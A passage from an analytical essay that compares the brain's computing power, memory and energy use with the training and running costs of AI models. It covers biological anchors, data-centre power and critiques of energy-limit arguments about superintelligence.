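Memory is a bigger problem for the gaming PC than arithmetic. At one byte per synapse, the brain's synapses would need at least 100 terabytes, while the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. Byrnes argues that the brain stores far less than its synapses could hold. He guesses that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would fit into 100 gigabytes and that it contains 100 times as much knowledge of language and facts as a person. If a tenth of the cortex holds that kind of knowledge, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes. Learning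 100 bits per second for 25 years would also come to about 10 gigabytes.

Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He didn't think this changed his conclusion much, but 100 gigabytes would no longer fit on the card, so it could affect the claim about a single gaming PC. Sandberg mentions a much lower estimate from a 1986 paper by the psychologist T. K. Landauer, which put a lifetime's learning at about a gigabit, or an eighth of a gigabyte.

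A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that the calculation assumes its conclusion, because it presumes that a language model from 2022 already stores everything human language ability requires, when the capacity required is the question at issue. Byrnes came to accept that spare capacity may also help a brain learn. He suggested that the brain might use its extra synapses to track a huge number of unlikely ideas in case evidence builds up for one of them. He thinks real AGI must keep learning while it works, so it can't discard this capacity after training. But he guesses that fewer than 1% of synaptic events involve such unlikely ideas, so a machine could store them in less accessible memory.

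Cannell replied that compressing knowledge can increase the computation needed for each answer. A compact network may have to use all its parameters every time, while a larger one can store the same knowledge and use only a small part of its parameters. He also argued that graphics cards are poorly suited to the brain's sparse connections. A card works best on full grids of numbers, so it would have to process at least ten times as many connections as the brain has, most of them zeros. At 100 updates a second, that comes to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought the cards' limited memory speed alone would make about 100 of them necessary.

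Byrnes tested the claim about compression by comparing GPT-3 with the brain. He estimated that GPT-3 takes 3×10^11 FLOPs to process and learn from a small piece of text. If a comparable thought takes a tenth of the cortex 0.3 seconds, and the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, the thought takes 3×10^12 FLOPs. GPT-3, the more compact of the two, would then need a tenth as much arithmetic, although Cannell's argument implies that it should need more. Cannell's own figures were closer to equal. Neither calculation is very reliable, because a step of GPT-3 and a human thought may not accomplish the same amount. But they provide little evidence that compact storage requires thousands of times more arithmetic.

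10^14 FLOP/s is a reasonable guess for the arithmetic, but the claim that everything fits on one gaming PC needs much more support. Cannell's objections apply most strongly to a program that copies the brain's sparse network, and Byrnes doesn't propose such a program.

### Cannell's case that not much less would do

Cannell thinks the brain's circuits, as well as its cells, are efficient. In *Brain Efficiency*, he notes that people can recognise a complicated scene in 0.1 to 1 second. At about 10 milliseconds per step, that allows only a dozen to a hundred steps, which he considers close to the minimum. He concludes that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware at the same clock speed.

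His other main evidence is that successful AI methods resemble the brain. When researchers train artificial networks on natural images, the first layers usually learn to detect edges, much as the first visual area of the cortex does. Mathematical theory also explains why edge detectors represent such images well. Networks trained under brain-like restrictions also develop other features of the visual system, such as areas specialised for particular categories. If evolution and engineering arrived at the same solution independently, it is probably a good one.

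Cannell finds no evidence that the brain learns inefficiently either. He estimates that AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, matched human champions after about 40,000 games. A professional might play that many in ten years. But AlphaZero evaluates at least ten times as many imagined positions between moves as a person does, so Cannell thinks the brain learns more from each one.

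The number of steps is a weak guide to the amount of computation. In the search through an alphabetical list, for example, the method with the fewest steps can need by far the most operations. A brain that uses close to the fewest possible steps could therefore still perform many more operations than necessary.

The similarity between brains and AI models is better evidence, but the models aren't fully independent of the brain. Researchers took the idea of artificial neural networks from the brain, and now run these networks on chips built for that kind of arithmetic. The similarity may also be shallower than it looks. In the discussion of his essay, Byrnes imagined scientists who knew only the simplest kind of artificial network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. If the visual cortex worked like a more efficient network that reuses its edge detectors, these scientists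 would still find the same features in corresponding layers of the cortex and their own network. They could easily conclude, wrongly, that the cortex used the simpler design.

Even a perfect match would show only that two known designs need similar amounts of computation. A design that nobody has thought of could need much less. Birds fly very efficiently, but an engineer who had studied only birds could not have worked out what a jet aircraft would do. The comparison shows that a good natural design needn't be the only good one, but it gives no reason to expect an alternative to need less computation, since a jet uses far more power than a bird. Cannell's evidence makes very large reductions in computation less likely for tasks such as vision, but it is much weaker for mathematics or science.

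### Evidence from people and animals

Some people live with much less brain than usual. To stop severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes perform a hemispherectomy, removing or disconnecting one cerebral hemisphere (half of the large, folded upper part of the brain). *Reorganization of the Social Brain* reports on four adults who had undergone the operation, three on the right side and one on the left. Their general thinking was strikingly intact, but they varied in how well they handled social and emotional information. *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection* found largely normal visual perception in nine children who had lost anything from a small piece of cortex to a whole hemisphere.

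Larger groups show a similar pattern. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a review of people missing one hemisphere since before birth, cites a study by Pulsifer and colleagues of 71 children who had a hemispherectomy at an average age of about seven. Their cognitive performance changed little after surgery. The review concludes that one hemisphere, connected to an intact brainstem, is enough for higher cognitive abilities to develop. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* cites a study of 44 patients in which cognition remained stable after hemispherectomy in 64%.

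Many of these patients already had impairments before surgery, so stable performance afterwards doesn't mean normal performance. The removed hemisphere was also diseased, so the other may have already taken over much of its work. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that people with one hemisphere are worse than usual at recognising words and faces.

A case of sudden damage avoids part of this problem. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, studied a middle-aged man who had a functional hemispherectomy as an adult, after a massive stroke. Six years later he was high-functioning, and brain scans showed stronger connections between the networks in his remaining hemisphere than in those of 20 healthy people. But he is only one patient, and doctors are more likely to write about remarkable recoveries.

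Hemispherectomy cases show at most that people can do without about half of the cortex. The patients keep the cerebellum and other lower parts of the brain, which contain most of its neurons. Even halving the estimate for the whole brain would only reduce it from 10^15 to 5×10^14 FLOP/s, a small change in a range that spans a factor of ten thousand. These cases can't show whether a thousandth of the brain's computation would be enough for general intelligence.

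Differences between healthy people suggest another way that general intelligence might need less computation than the brain uses. Brains of about the same size and power can differ greatly in what they achieve. A trained mathematician can solve in minutes a problem that most people would never solve, so what a brain has learned and how it is organised must matter as well as how much it computes. A better-organised mind could presumably do ordinary work with less computation. But we can't infer how much less from these differences, because the fact that one person solves ten times as many problems as another doesn't show that a tenth of a brain could do an average person's work.

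Comparisons between species also show that having many neurons isn't enough to produce anything like human science. According to *Brain Efficiency*, an elephant has about 250 billion neurons and a human about 80 billion. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, where humans have about 20 billion. Humans also have language and can build on what earlier generations learned, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in achievement comes from their brains.

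Small-brained animals provide some evidence about how little computation intelligence might need. Crows can solve some problems that many animals with larger brains can't, so those problems don't require a large brain. But this isn't evidence that a crow-sized brain could learn law or physics.

Christiano also said that playing chess much better than a human takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes checked this by comparing a chess network of under 50 million parameters with a honeybee's brain, which has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. The network is much smaller, but it reuses its parameters on each of the board's 64 squares. At 50 million parameters, evaluating one position would take about 6×10^9 FLOPs. If each of the bee's synapses received one spike per second, its brain would have only 10^9 synaptic events per second. The comparison therefore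 supports Christiano's claim for memory but not for computation.

### Whether people can find the design

A program that needs only 10^14 FLOP/s is useless until someone writes or trains it. According to Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also made an early estimate of the brain's computing power, recognised how hard that might be.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the essential design behind human intelligence is probably fairly simple. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks they all run much the same learning method. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in the genome. Humans and chimpanzees separated too recently for evolution to have added very much, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design.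 Byrnes expects that once people understand the method, a single gaming graphics card will be enough even to train a human-level AI.

The genome limits how long the recipe can be, but a short recipe can be very hard to find. Byrnes acknowledges that researchers have tried and failed for decades to understand the cortex. He concedes that inventors rarely overlook a very profitable breakthrough for many years, but he points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, which people could have thought of much earlier.

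Byrnes's biggest doubt about his own estimate is that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with more computation. Human-level machines could then use thousands of times as much computation as the brain, even if a much smaller program would have been enough.

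## What it costs to produce an intelligent system rather than run one

Researchers who don't know the brain's design can often compensate with more training. The brain's 20-watt figure includes none of that computation, since it is the power used by an adult brain that has already spent decades learning.

### Thirty years at 20 watts

Over 30 years (about 9.5×10^8 seconds), a 20-watt brain uses 1.9×10^10 joules, or 5.3 megawatt-hours. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, matching everything the brain does in that time would take about 10^24 FLOP.

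Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and chips, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, released the model in July 2025. Its training took about 530 times as much computation as the 30 years of brain activity. Epoch AI also estimated how much electricity the training used:

1. It took 246 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which is 28,000 years of work for a single chip.
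2. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and other hardware, such as network switches, multiplies this by 2.03.
3. Cooling and power conversion multiply the total by 1.2.
4. The average draw during training is about three-quarters of the peak.

The result is 310 gigawatt-hours, or 59,000 times what the brain uses in 30 years. The gap in energy is about 110 times as large as the gap in computation because the training performed about 4.5×10^11 FLOP per joule, while a machine that did 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts would perform 5×10^13.

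Unlike the energy ratio, the compute ratio depends on how many operations the brain performs. The table shows how many 30-year lifetimes each training run equals. The figure for GPT-3 (2020) comes from *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), and the figure for GPT-4 (2023) comes from Epoch AI. The 10^26 column uses Ostrovsky's figure for recent leading models, from *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

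| FLOP/s needed to match the brain | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-3 (3×10^23) | GPT-4 (2×10^25) | Recent leading model (10^26) | Grok 4 (5×10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 33 | 2,200 | 11,000 | 53,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 0.3 | 22 | 110 | 530 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5 |

At the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power, training GPT-4 took less computation than a person's brain performs by age 30, and training Grok 4 took only about five times that 30-year total.

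The models' figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI relied largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI expects its figures to be right within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, depending on how good the evidence is. Even the largest of these factors is less than the factor of 10,000 between the top and bottom rows.

Some of the strongest models of 2026 may have needed less training compute than Grok 4. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most of its leading models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often "considerably less". Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of the Claude models it released that year, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

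### What counts as the brain's training

Comparing a training run with a lifetime assumes that people learn most of what they know after they are born. The genome's small size supports this. Storing the strengths of 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each would take about 59 terabytes, nearly 80,000 times the genome's 750 megabytes, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* therefore argues that evolution is highly unlikely to have tuned each synapse separately.

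Babies still start with some built-in structure. A short genetic rule can build a lot of useful structure if cells follow it millions of times, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. In machine-learning terms, the genome is like the code that sets up a network and its learning method, perhaps with some useful starting values, and a lifetime is like the training run.

The case for including evolution is that the learning method has to be discovered before it can be used. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human genome. An AI company can't copy the brain's learning method from the genome because nobody knows how to read it there, so the company has to find its own method by experiment. According to Ostrovsky, final training runs made up less than a quarter of the computation that OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on research and development.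 The rest went to experiments, failed approaches and models that nobody outside the companies used.

People also do much of the searching themselves. If 100,000 researchers each worked on AI for ten years, at 2,000 hours a year and 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, their brains would perform about 7×10^27 FLOPs, 14 times as many as Grok 4's training used. A fair comparison therefore compares one training run with one lifetime, and the whole history of AI research with evolution. Mixing these levels makes either side look far more wasteful than it is.

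Culture complicates both comparisons. A child learns arithmetic that other people took thousands of years to work out, and a language model trains on text that people wrote. About 10^11 people have ever lived, so their thinking adds up to at most about 10^35 FLOP. Since children and models both learn from the results without repeating that thinking, it seems reasonable to leave it out of both totals.

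One lifetime of learning can also be too low an estimate of the compute needed to produce rare abilities. If only one in 10,000 serious students of Go becomes a world champion, and nobody can tell in advance which one, then producing a champion takes 10,000 lifetimes of learning, or 10^28 FLOP. But the other students still learn to cook, drive and hold a conversation, so most of that learning isn't wasted.

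### How Cotra counted evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used both comparisons in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train such a system, and used several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the sum of about 10^24 FLOP. The evolution anchor adds up the work of all the nervous systems in our ancestors' populations:

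1. Animals with neurons first appeared roughly a billion years ago, or 3×10^16 seconds.
2. About 10^21 of these animals were alive at any one time, most of them as small as nematode worms.
3. A nervous system of that size performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, so together they performed 10^25.
4. Over the whole period, this comes to roughly 10^41 FLOP.

If the estimates of the population and of each animal's FLOP/s were each off by a factor of 100, the total could be anywhere from 10^37 to 10^45 FLOP. Nobody could repeat the search at anything like this scale. At the 10^12 FLOP per joule that Sharma considers realistic for 2026, 10^41 FLOP would use as much energy as the world's data centres would consume in about 67 billion years at their 2024 rate.

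Engineers would probably need far less computation than evolution used. Most of evolution's total comes from tiny animals, and a search for intelligence could skip most of them. Natural selection also favors any trait that helps an animal leave descendants, including thick fur and resistance to disease, so much of it had nothing to do with thinking. Each life provides very little information for selection, mainly how many offspring the animal had, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples.

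The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out the animals' environment. Predators, weather and food already existed in nature, but anyone repeating evolution in a computer would have to simulate them. If that took 100 times as much computation as the nervous systems, the total would be 10^43.

Luck is harder to account for. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here doesn't tell us how often it happens. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses this problem. If intelligence appears on only one in a million planets with animals, a typical repeat of Earth's history would not produce it, and 10^41 FLOP would usually not be enough.

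Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast and the lifetime anchor 5%. She gave another 10% to a genome anchor, which treats the genome's 750 million bytes as the parameters that training has to set. Testing each change to these parameters could take a whole lifetime of experience, or 10^24 FLOP, so a billion tests would take 10^33 FLOP.

Most of the remaining weight went to estimates that start from a network about as large as the brain and ask how much data it would need. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, which draws heavily on Cotra's work, shows how such a calculation goes. It treats one second of brain activity as one pass through a network, which takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs. At about 10 FLOPs per parameter, the network needs 10^12 to 10^16 parameters, and roughly twice as many if it is to make the best use of its training compute. The amount of data then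 follows from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to the results of many smaller training runs:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other symbols are constants that depend on the task. Both terms in the brackets have to shrink for the loss to keep falling, so a larger model is of limited use without more data. Matching the brain would take 10^12 to 10^26 pieces of data, depending on the task. The range is wide because the model gets feedback on every word in some tasks, but only after a long series of actions in others.

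### Whether biology can forecast AI

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that evolution, brains and AI programs use computation in such different ways that the amount one of them used doesn't tell you how much another will need. In his view, the compute an AI system needs falls as its designers learn more. He also argued that forecasts of this kind had been failing since Moravec's in the 1980s.

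Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he saw the anchors as a way to put bounds on a forecast rather than to pick a date. Cotra had also allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computation required would halve every two or three years.

The evolution anchor can serve as a rough upper bound. If a search as undirected as natural selection found general intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, a more directed search should need less, unless evolution was very lucky or relied heavily on its environment. The lifetime anchor is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because a better learning method than the brain's could need less than 10^24 FLOP, and people who don't know the brain's method could need far more. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest against using the lifetime anchor to predict when AI will arrive.

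Even so, the lifetime figure has proved the most useful anchor. Training GPT-3 took about a third of a lifetime's computation, and training GPT-4 took 22 lifetimes' worth. The models of 2026, which can prove major theorems and finish long software projects, mostly seem to have taken between 100 and several hundred. That is two or three orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor, about seven below the genome anchor and about 15 below the evolution anchor. In hindsight, the lifetime anchor's 5% weight was too low. Cotra originally put the median date for transformative AI around 2050 and moved it up to about 2040 in 2022.

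This could partly be a coincidence. Companies train models with as much computation as they can afford, and by the mid-2020s they could afford a few hundred lifetimes of brain computation. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training with about 10^26 FLOP has produced models that can do a great deal of intellectual work, but a better method might have needed only a hundredth of that. The models still fail at some things that almost anyone can do, and nobody knows how much more training would fix that.

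Forecasts about the price of computation have held up better. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and found that this amount had grown roughly tenfold every five to ten years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training cost $490 million, which works out to 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so the price fell at the fast end of that range.

### How much a child hears

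A child has heard at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Alex Warstadt and colleagues capped the training text at this amount in the BabyLM Challenge (2023), a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears.

Ordinary language models train on far more words than the child hears. GPT-3 trained on 3×10^11 tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 2,200 times as many words as the child hears. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, took 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, which implies about 16 trillion tokens, or nearly 120,000 times as many words as the child hears.

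Some of this gap exists because the models learn about more subjects than a child does. Llama's training text covers chemistry, law, programming and many languages, and no 13-year-old knows all that. The best entries in the BabyLM Challenge learned a good deal of English grammar from 100 million words, so fluency in a language takes much less text than a full training run uses.

Children also learn from what they see. Moravec estimates that a million fibres from the eye each carry ten one-bit signals a second. At that rate, one eye would send the brain about 340 terabytes in 13 years of waking life, while Llama's training text is perhaps 20 to 60 terabytes. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason, so sight can't explain most of the difference.

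The genome may also help explain how children learn language from so few words. The 100 million words take up about 600 megabytes as plain text, slightly less than the genome can hold. If even a small part of the genome prepares the brain for language, a child could start with a useful advantage over a network with random weights.

Even with that advantage, children show that it is possible to learn from far less data than current models use, but not that it takes less computation. If a child's brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 4×10^15 FLOPs for every word it hears by the age of 13, over a thousand times as many as Llama used per word of training. The brain does many other things in that time, but it may also learn more from each word by using more computation on it, for instance to connect it with what the child already knows. AI companies might similarly be able to train on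 less text by using more computation.

Some evidence suggests that learning methods are still improving quickly. Researchers can track this through pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well the model compresses information in text. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

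Larger models and more data also lower the loss, so the figures alone don't prove that OpenAI found better methods. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and progress on other kinds of text may have been slower. But Anthropic says that most of its models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which makes it less likely that scale alone explains the recent progress across the industry. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov supposes that new methods in 2026 were worth about as much as tripling training compute.

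Grok 4 supports the same conclusion. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the model was trained on more data than any earlier one but didn't seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had made.

### One training run, many users

A company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, but every person has to learn to read from the beginning. Grok 4's 310 gigawatt-hours of training energy is far more than one brain's 5.3 megawatt-hours, but divided among a billion users it would be 310 watt-hours each, about what a brain uses in 15.5 hours. Grok 4 doesn't have that many users, but ChatGPT had roughly a billion a week in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky.

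Ostrovsky estimates that answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That isn't much more than Bahi's figure of 0.34 watt-hours, which excludes training. An answer takes roughly 10^14 FLOP, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much computation as a trillion answers. A billion people each asking ten questions a week would reach a trillion in about two years, after which running the model would have taken more computation than the final training run.

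A comparison with human workers depends on how long the results of training stay in use. Someone who learns for 30 years and then works for 35 uses about 150 kilowatt-hours of brain energy on learning per year of work. If a company replaced Grok 4 after one year, it would need to run about two million copies, each doing one person's job, to bring the training energy per year of work down to the same level.

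That number depends heavily on what counts as the energy needed to raise a person. Using the whole body's 100 watts instead of the brain's 20 lowers it to about 400,000 copies. By Epoch AI's figures, the average American uses about 81 megawatt-hours a year for all purposes, including heating, transport and industry. Counting all of that for 30 years lowers the number to about 4,500 copies, and Grok 4's training then used as much energy as raising 130 Americans. These figures leave out the energy xAI used for experiments and the energy its suppliers used to make the chips.

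A company doesn't always have to train from scratch when it replaces a model. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue training their existing models, which would spread the cost of the first run over several releases. People can't do the same, because a student can learn from a teacher's words but can't start with a copy of the teacher's synapses.

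## Whether energy supply limits intelligence at and above the human level

Once a company has a trained model, the number of copies it can run depends on the chips and power it can get. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million human brains. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis could draw 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, could draw 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

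On the central estimates, machines need much more power than brains to do the same amount of thinking. If matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, and AI hardware performs the 10^12 FLOP per joule that Sharma considers realistic, one brain-equivalent needs 1 kilowatt. The last column of the table uses that figure.

| Source of power | Watts | Human brains on the same power | Brain-equivalents on 2026 hardware |
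|---|---|---|---|
| A 1-gigawatt data centre | 10^9 | 50 million | 1 million |
| All data centres, 2024 average | 4.7×10^10 | 2.3 billion | 47 million |
| World electricity supply | 3×10^12 | 150 billion | 3 billion |
| All the energy people use | 2×10^13 | 1 trillion | 20 billion |

Using Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would make the numbers in the last column up to a hundred times larger or smaller. The numbers also depend on many copies sharing one set of parameters, because minds with separate parameters would fill the available memory long before they used all the available computing power.

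Data centres used only about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024. Sharma concludes that people's choices about how to allocate energy, rather than physical capacity, limit the amount of machine thinking. That is right for most of the range of power needed per brain-equivalent. At the top of the range, each brain-equivalent would need 100 kilowatts, and all the world's electricity would run only 30 million of them.

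Energy could still become a limit if demand keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, in about ten years a single site would need as much electricity as the world now produces, so the trend has to slow well before then.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calculates that energy demand would reach a thermal limit for the planet in 67 years if it grew by 15% a year, a rate the paper attributes to AI infrastructure. But this applies AI's growth rate to all human energy use. If only data centres grew that fast, they would reach the same limit about 40 years later. Demand at that limit would be about 22,000 times what all of humanity uses now, so the limit is very far above the human level.

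### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4×10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits. That would be enough to run about 5×10^35 human brains, if each performs 10^15 operations per second.

Quantum mechanics limits how many times per second a system can change from one state to a clearly different one. The limit rises with the system's energy, E, and equals 2E/πħ, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Lloyd takes E to be all the energy in a kilogram of matter, mc², or about 9×10^16 joules.

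In a real computer, nearly all of that energy is in the mass of its atoms. To use it for computing, the machine would have to stop being ordinary matter. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would look like a litre of radiation at about a billion degrees, or "a small piece of the Big Bang". If nothing held the radiation in, it would give off at least as much power as the sun, and no known material could contain it.

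Lloyd's limit also can't be used to estimate a computer's electricity use, because it depends on how much energy the computer contains, while the Landauer bound concerns how much it must release as heat. Even as a theoretical maximum, Lloyd's limit may be too high. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravitational effects lower it by three orders of magnitude for a highly parallel machine and by nine for one that works in sequence. The limit therefore shows that the most basic laws of physics allow vastly more computation, but not that anyone could achieve it in practice.

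### Krauss's 10 terawatts

Some writers think energy supply will keep machines from reaching even human-level intelligence. Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, estimated that a computer with the human mind's capability would need more than 10 terawatts. Matching the brain's 10 watts would take 40 doublings of efficiency, which he thought very unlikely without a basic change in how computers work.

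Krauss doesn't explain where the 10 terawatts comes from. Sandberg converted it into 4×10^20 operations per second by assuming 25 nanojoules per operation, an average that included many old and inefficient machines. Sandberg notes that the Titan X, a graphics card of the time, used 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP. On such cards, 4×10^20 FLOP/s would have taken 16 gigawatts, and 10^15 FLOP/s only 40 kilowatts. At Sharma's efficiency for 2026, 4×10^20 FLOP/s takes 400 megawatts, less than half of what the New Carlisle site can draw.

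Sandberg also compared the estimate with what computers could already do. In 2015 a graphics card drawing about 100 watts could transcribe speech fairly well. If a whole mind needed 10 terawatts, the card was using 10^-11 of that power, which is less than one neuron's share. Recognising speech is a small part of what a brain does, but it surely takes more than one neuron's share, which suggests that the estimate is too high.

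Krauss's argument depends most on the premise that a thinking machine must perform as many operations as his figure implies. Sandberg objects that even a good estimate of the computation needed to copy the brain would not settle how much intelligence needs, because a machine might work directly with higher-level ideas instead of billions of neural firings. The 120-year wait also depends on how fast efficiency improves, but a company that can supply a kilowatt or a megawatt per mind doesn't have to wait for a machine that runs on 10 watts. Krauss saw no other obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine, so his argument was about timing.

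### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a far larger number and show how they got it. Their "Erasi equation" gives the power a superintelligence would need:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the brain's power, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer uses to do the brain's work, G is the number of people the machine has to match together, and s is how far it has to surpass them. They derive f from the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulation of mouse brain tissue:

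1. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts.
2. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it would take 2.7 gigawatts.
3. They take this to mean that the brain is 9×10^8 times more efficient.
4. The simulation needed more than eight hours for each second of brain activity, so it ran about 30,000 times too slowly. Multiplying by 30,000 gives an f of 2.7×10^13.

They use all 8 billion people for G. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. The result is 7.8×10^24 watts, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. A machine that had to surpass only one person would still need 9.7×10^14 watts, about 800 times U.S. capacity.

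The third step contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.3×10^8, so f and both results are four times too high. The error hardly matters for a conclusion this extreme. The larger problem is that f reflects the energy one project's hardware needs to run a detailed biological simulation. On the same figures, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4×10^23 FLOP/s, more than four million times the top of Carlsmith's range. A 20-watt brain can't be doing that many operations if each one erases a bit, because the Landauer bound allows it only 6.7×10^21 erasures per second. Most of the computation in such a simulation must come from describing neurons in a form that suits neither the computer nor the task.

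The next table keeps their equation and their factor of three but changes the other inputs.

| Power to do one brain's work | Number of people to match | Power for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2×10^14 W (Stiefel and Coggan) | 8 billion | 7.8×10^24 W |
| 3.2×10^14 W (Stiefel and Coggan) | 1 | 9.7×10^14 W |
| 1 kW (10^15 FLOP/s on 2026 hardware) | 8 billion | 24 TW |
| 1 kW | 8 million | 24 GW |
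| 1 kW | 1 | 3 kW |

The 8 million comes from an earlier version of their paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which they assumed that 1% of people plan and coordinate humanity's activities and spend a tenth of their lives doing so. To match 8 million people, a superintelligence would need about half the power that the world's data centres used in 2024, and to match all 8 billion, it would need slightly more energy than humanity uses for everything. So once f has a more realistic value, the answer depends mainly on how many people a superintelligence has to match.

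Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine needn't copy the brain, but insist that it would still have to do as much computation as the brain does. They don't think clever programs could avoid this. In their view, leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but the machine would still need an impossible amount of energy. They compare this to a car and an ox, which are built differently but must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance.

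The comparison fails because a mental task does not require a fixed amount of computation. A computer sorts a thousand items with about 10^4 comparisons, while a person's brain uses perhaps 10^18 operations to do the same. Stiefel and Coggan's claim that clever algorithms were not robust, flexible or adaptable enough to be truly intelligent has also held up poorly. The models of 2026 still have gaps, but they do a great deal of flexible intellectual work with perhaps a billionth of the computation that the Blue Brain figures imply.

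Coggan, writing with Chiel and others, returned to the equation in a 2026 paper. They caution that its result depends on what people currently know about the brain's computations, and they use it to argue for research on hardware that borrows from biology. The Blue Brain figures support that conclusion better than they support a limit on superintelligence, because they show how badly current chips suit detailed models of neurons.

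### Cannell's slower takeoff

Cannell accepts that machines will surpass people but expects a slower takeoff, because hardware would have little room to improve after matching the brain if the brain is near the practical limit of efficiency. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than that limit, hardware efficiency could double 20 more times after matching it, and AI systems that design chips might achieve those doublings quickly.

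Critics answered that a machine doesn't have to be efficient if it can be large. In the discussion of Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, the commenter habryka wrote that a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". A machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull, and humanity uses only a tiny part of its energy supply to run brains.

Cannell replied that a 1-gigawatt power plant could supply about a million GPUs, which in April 2023 was 50 to 100 times the size of the largest clusters. He expected such a site to cost more than $100 billion. He said the project was not currently achievable because Nvidia would have had to grow about tenfold to make the chips.

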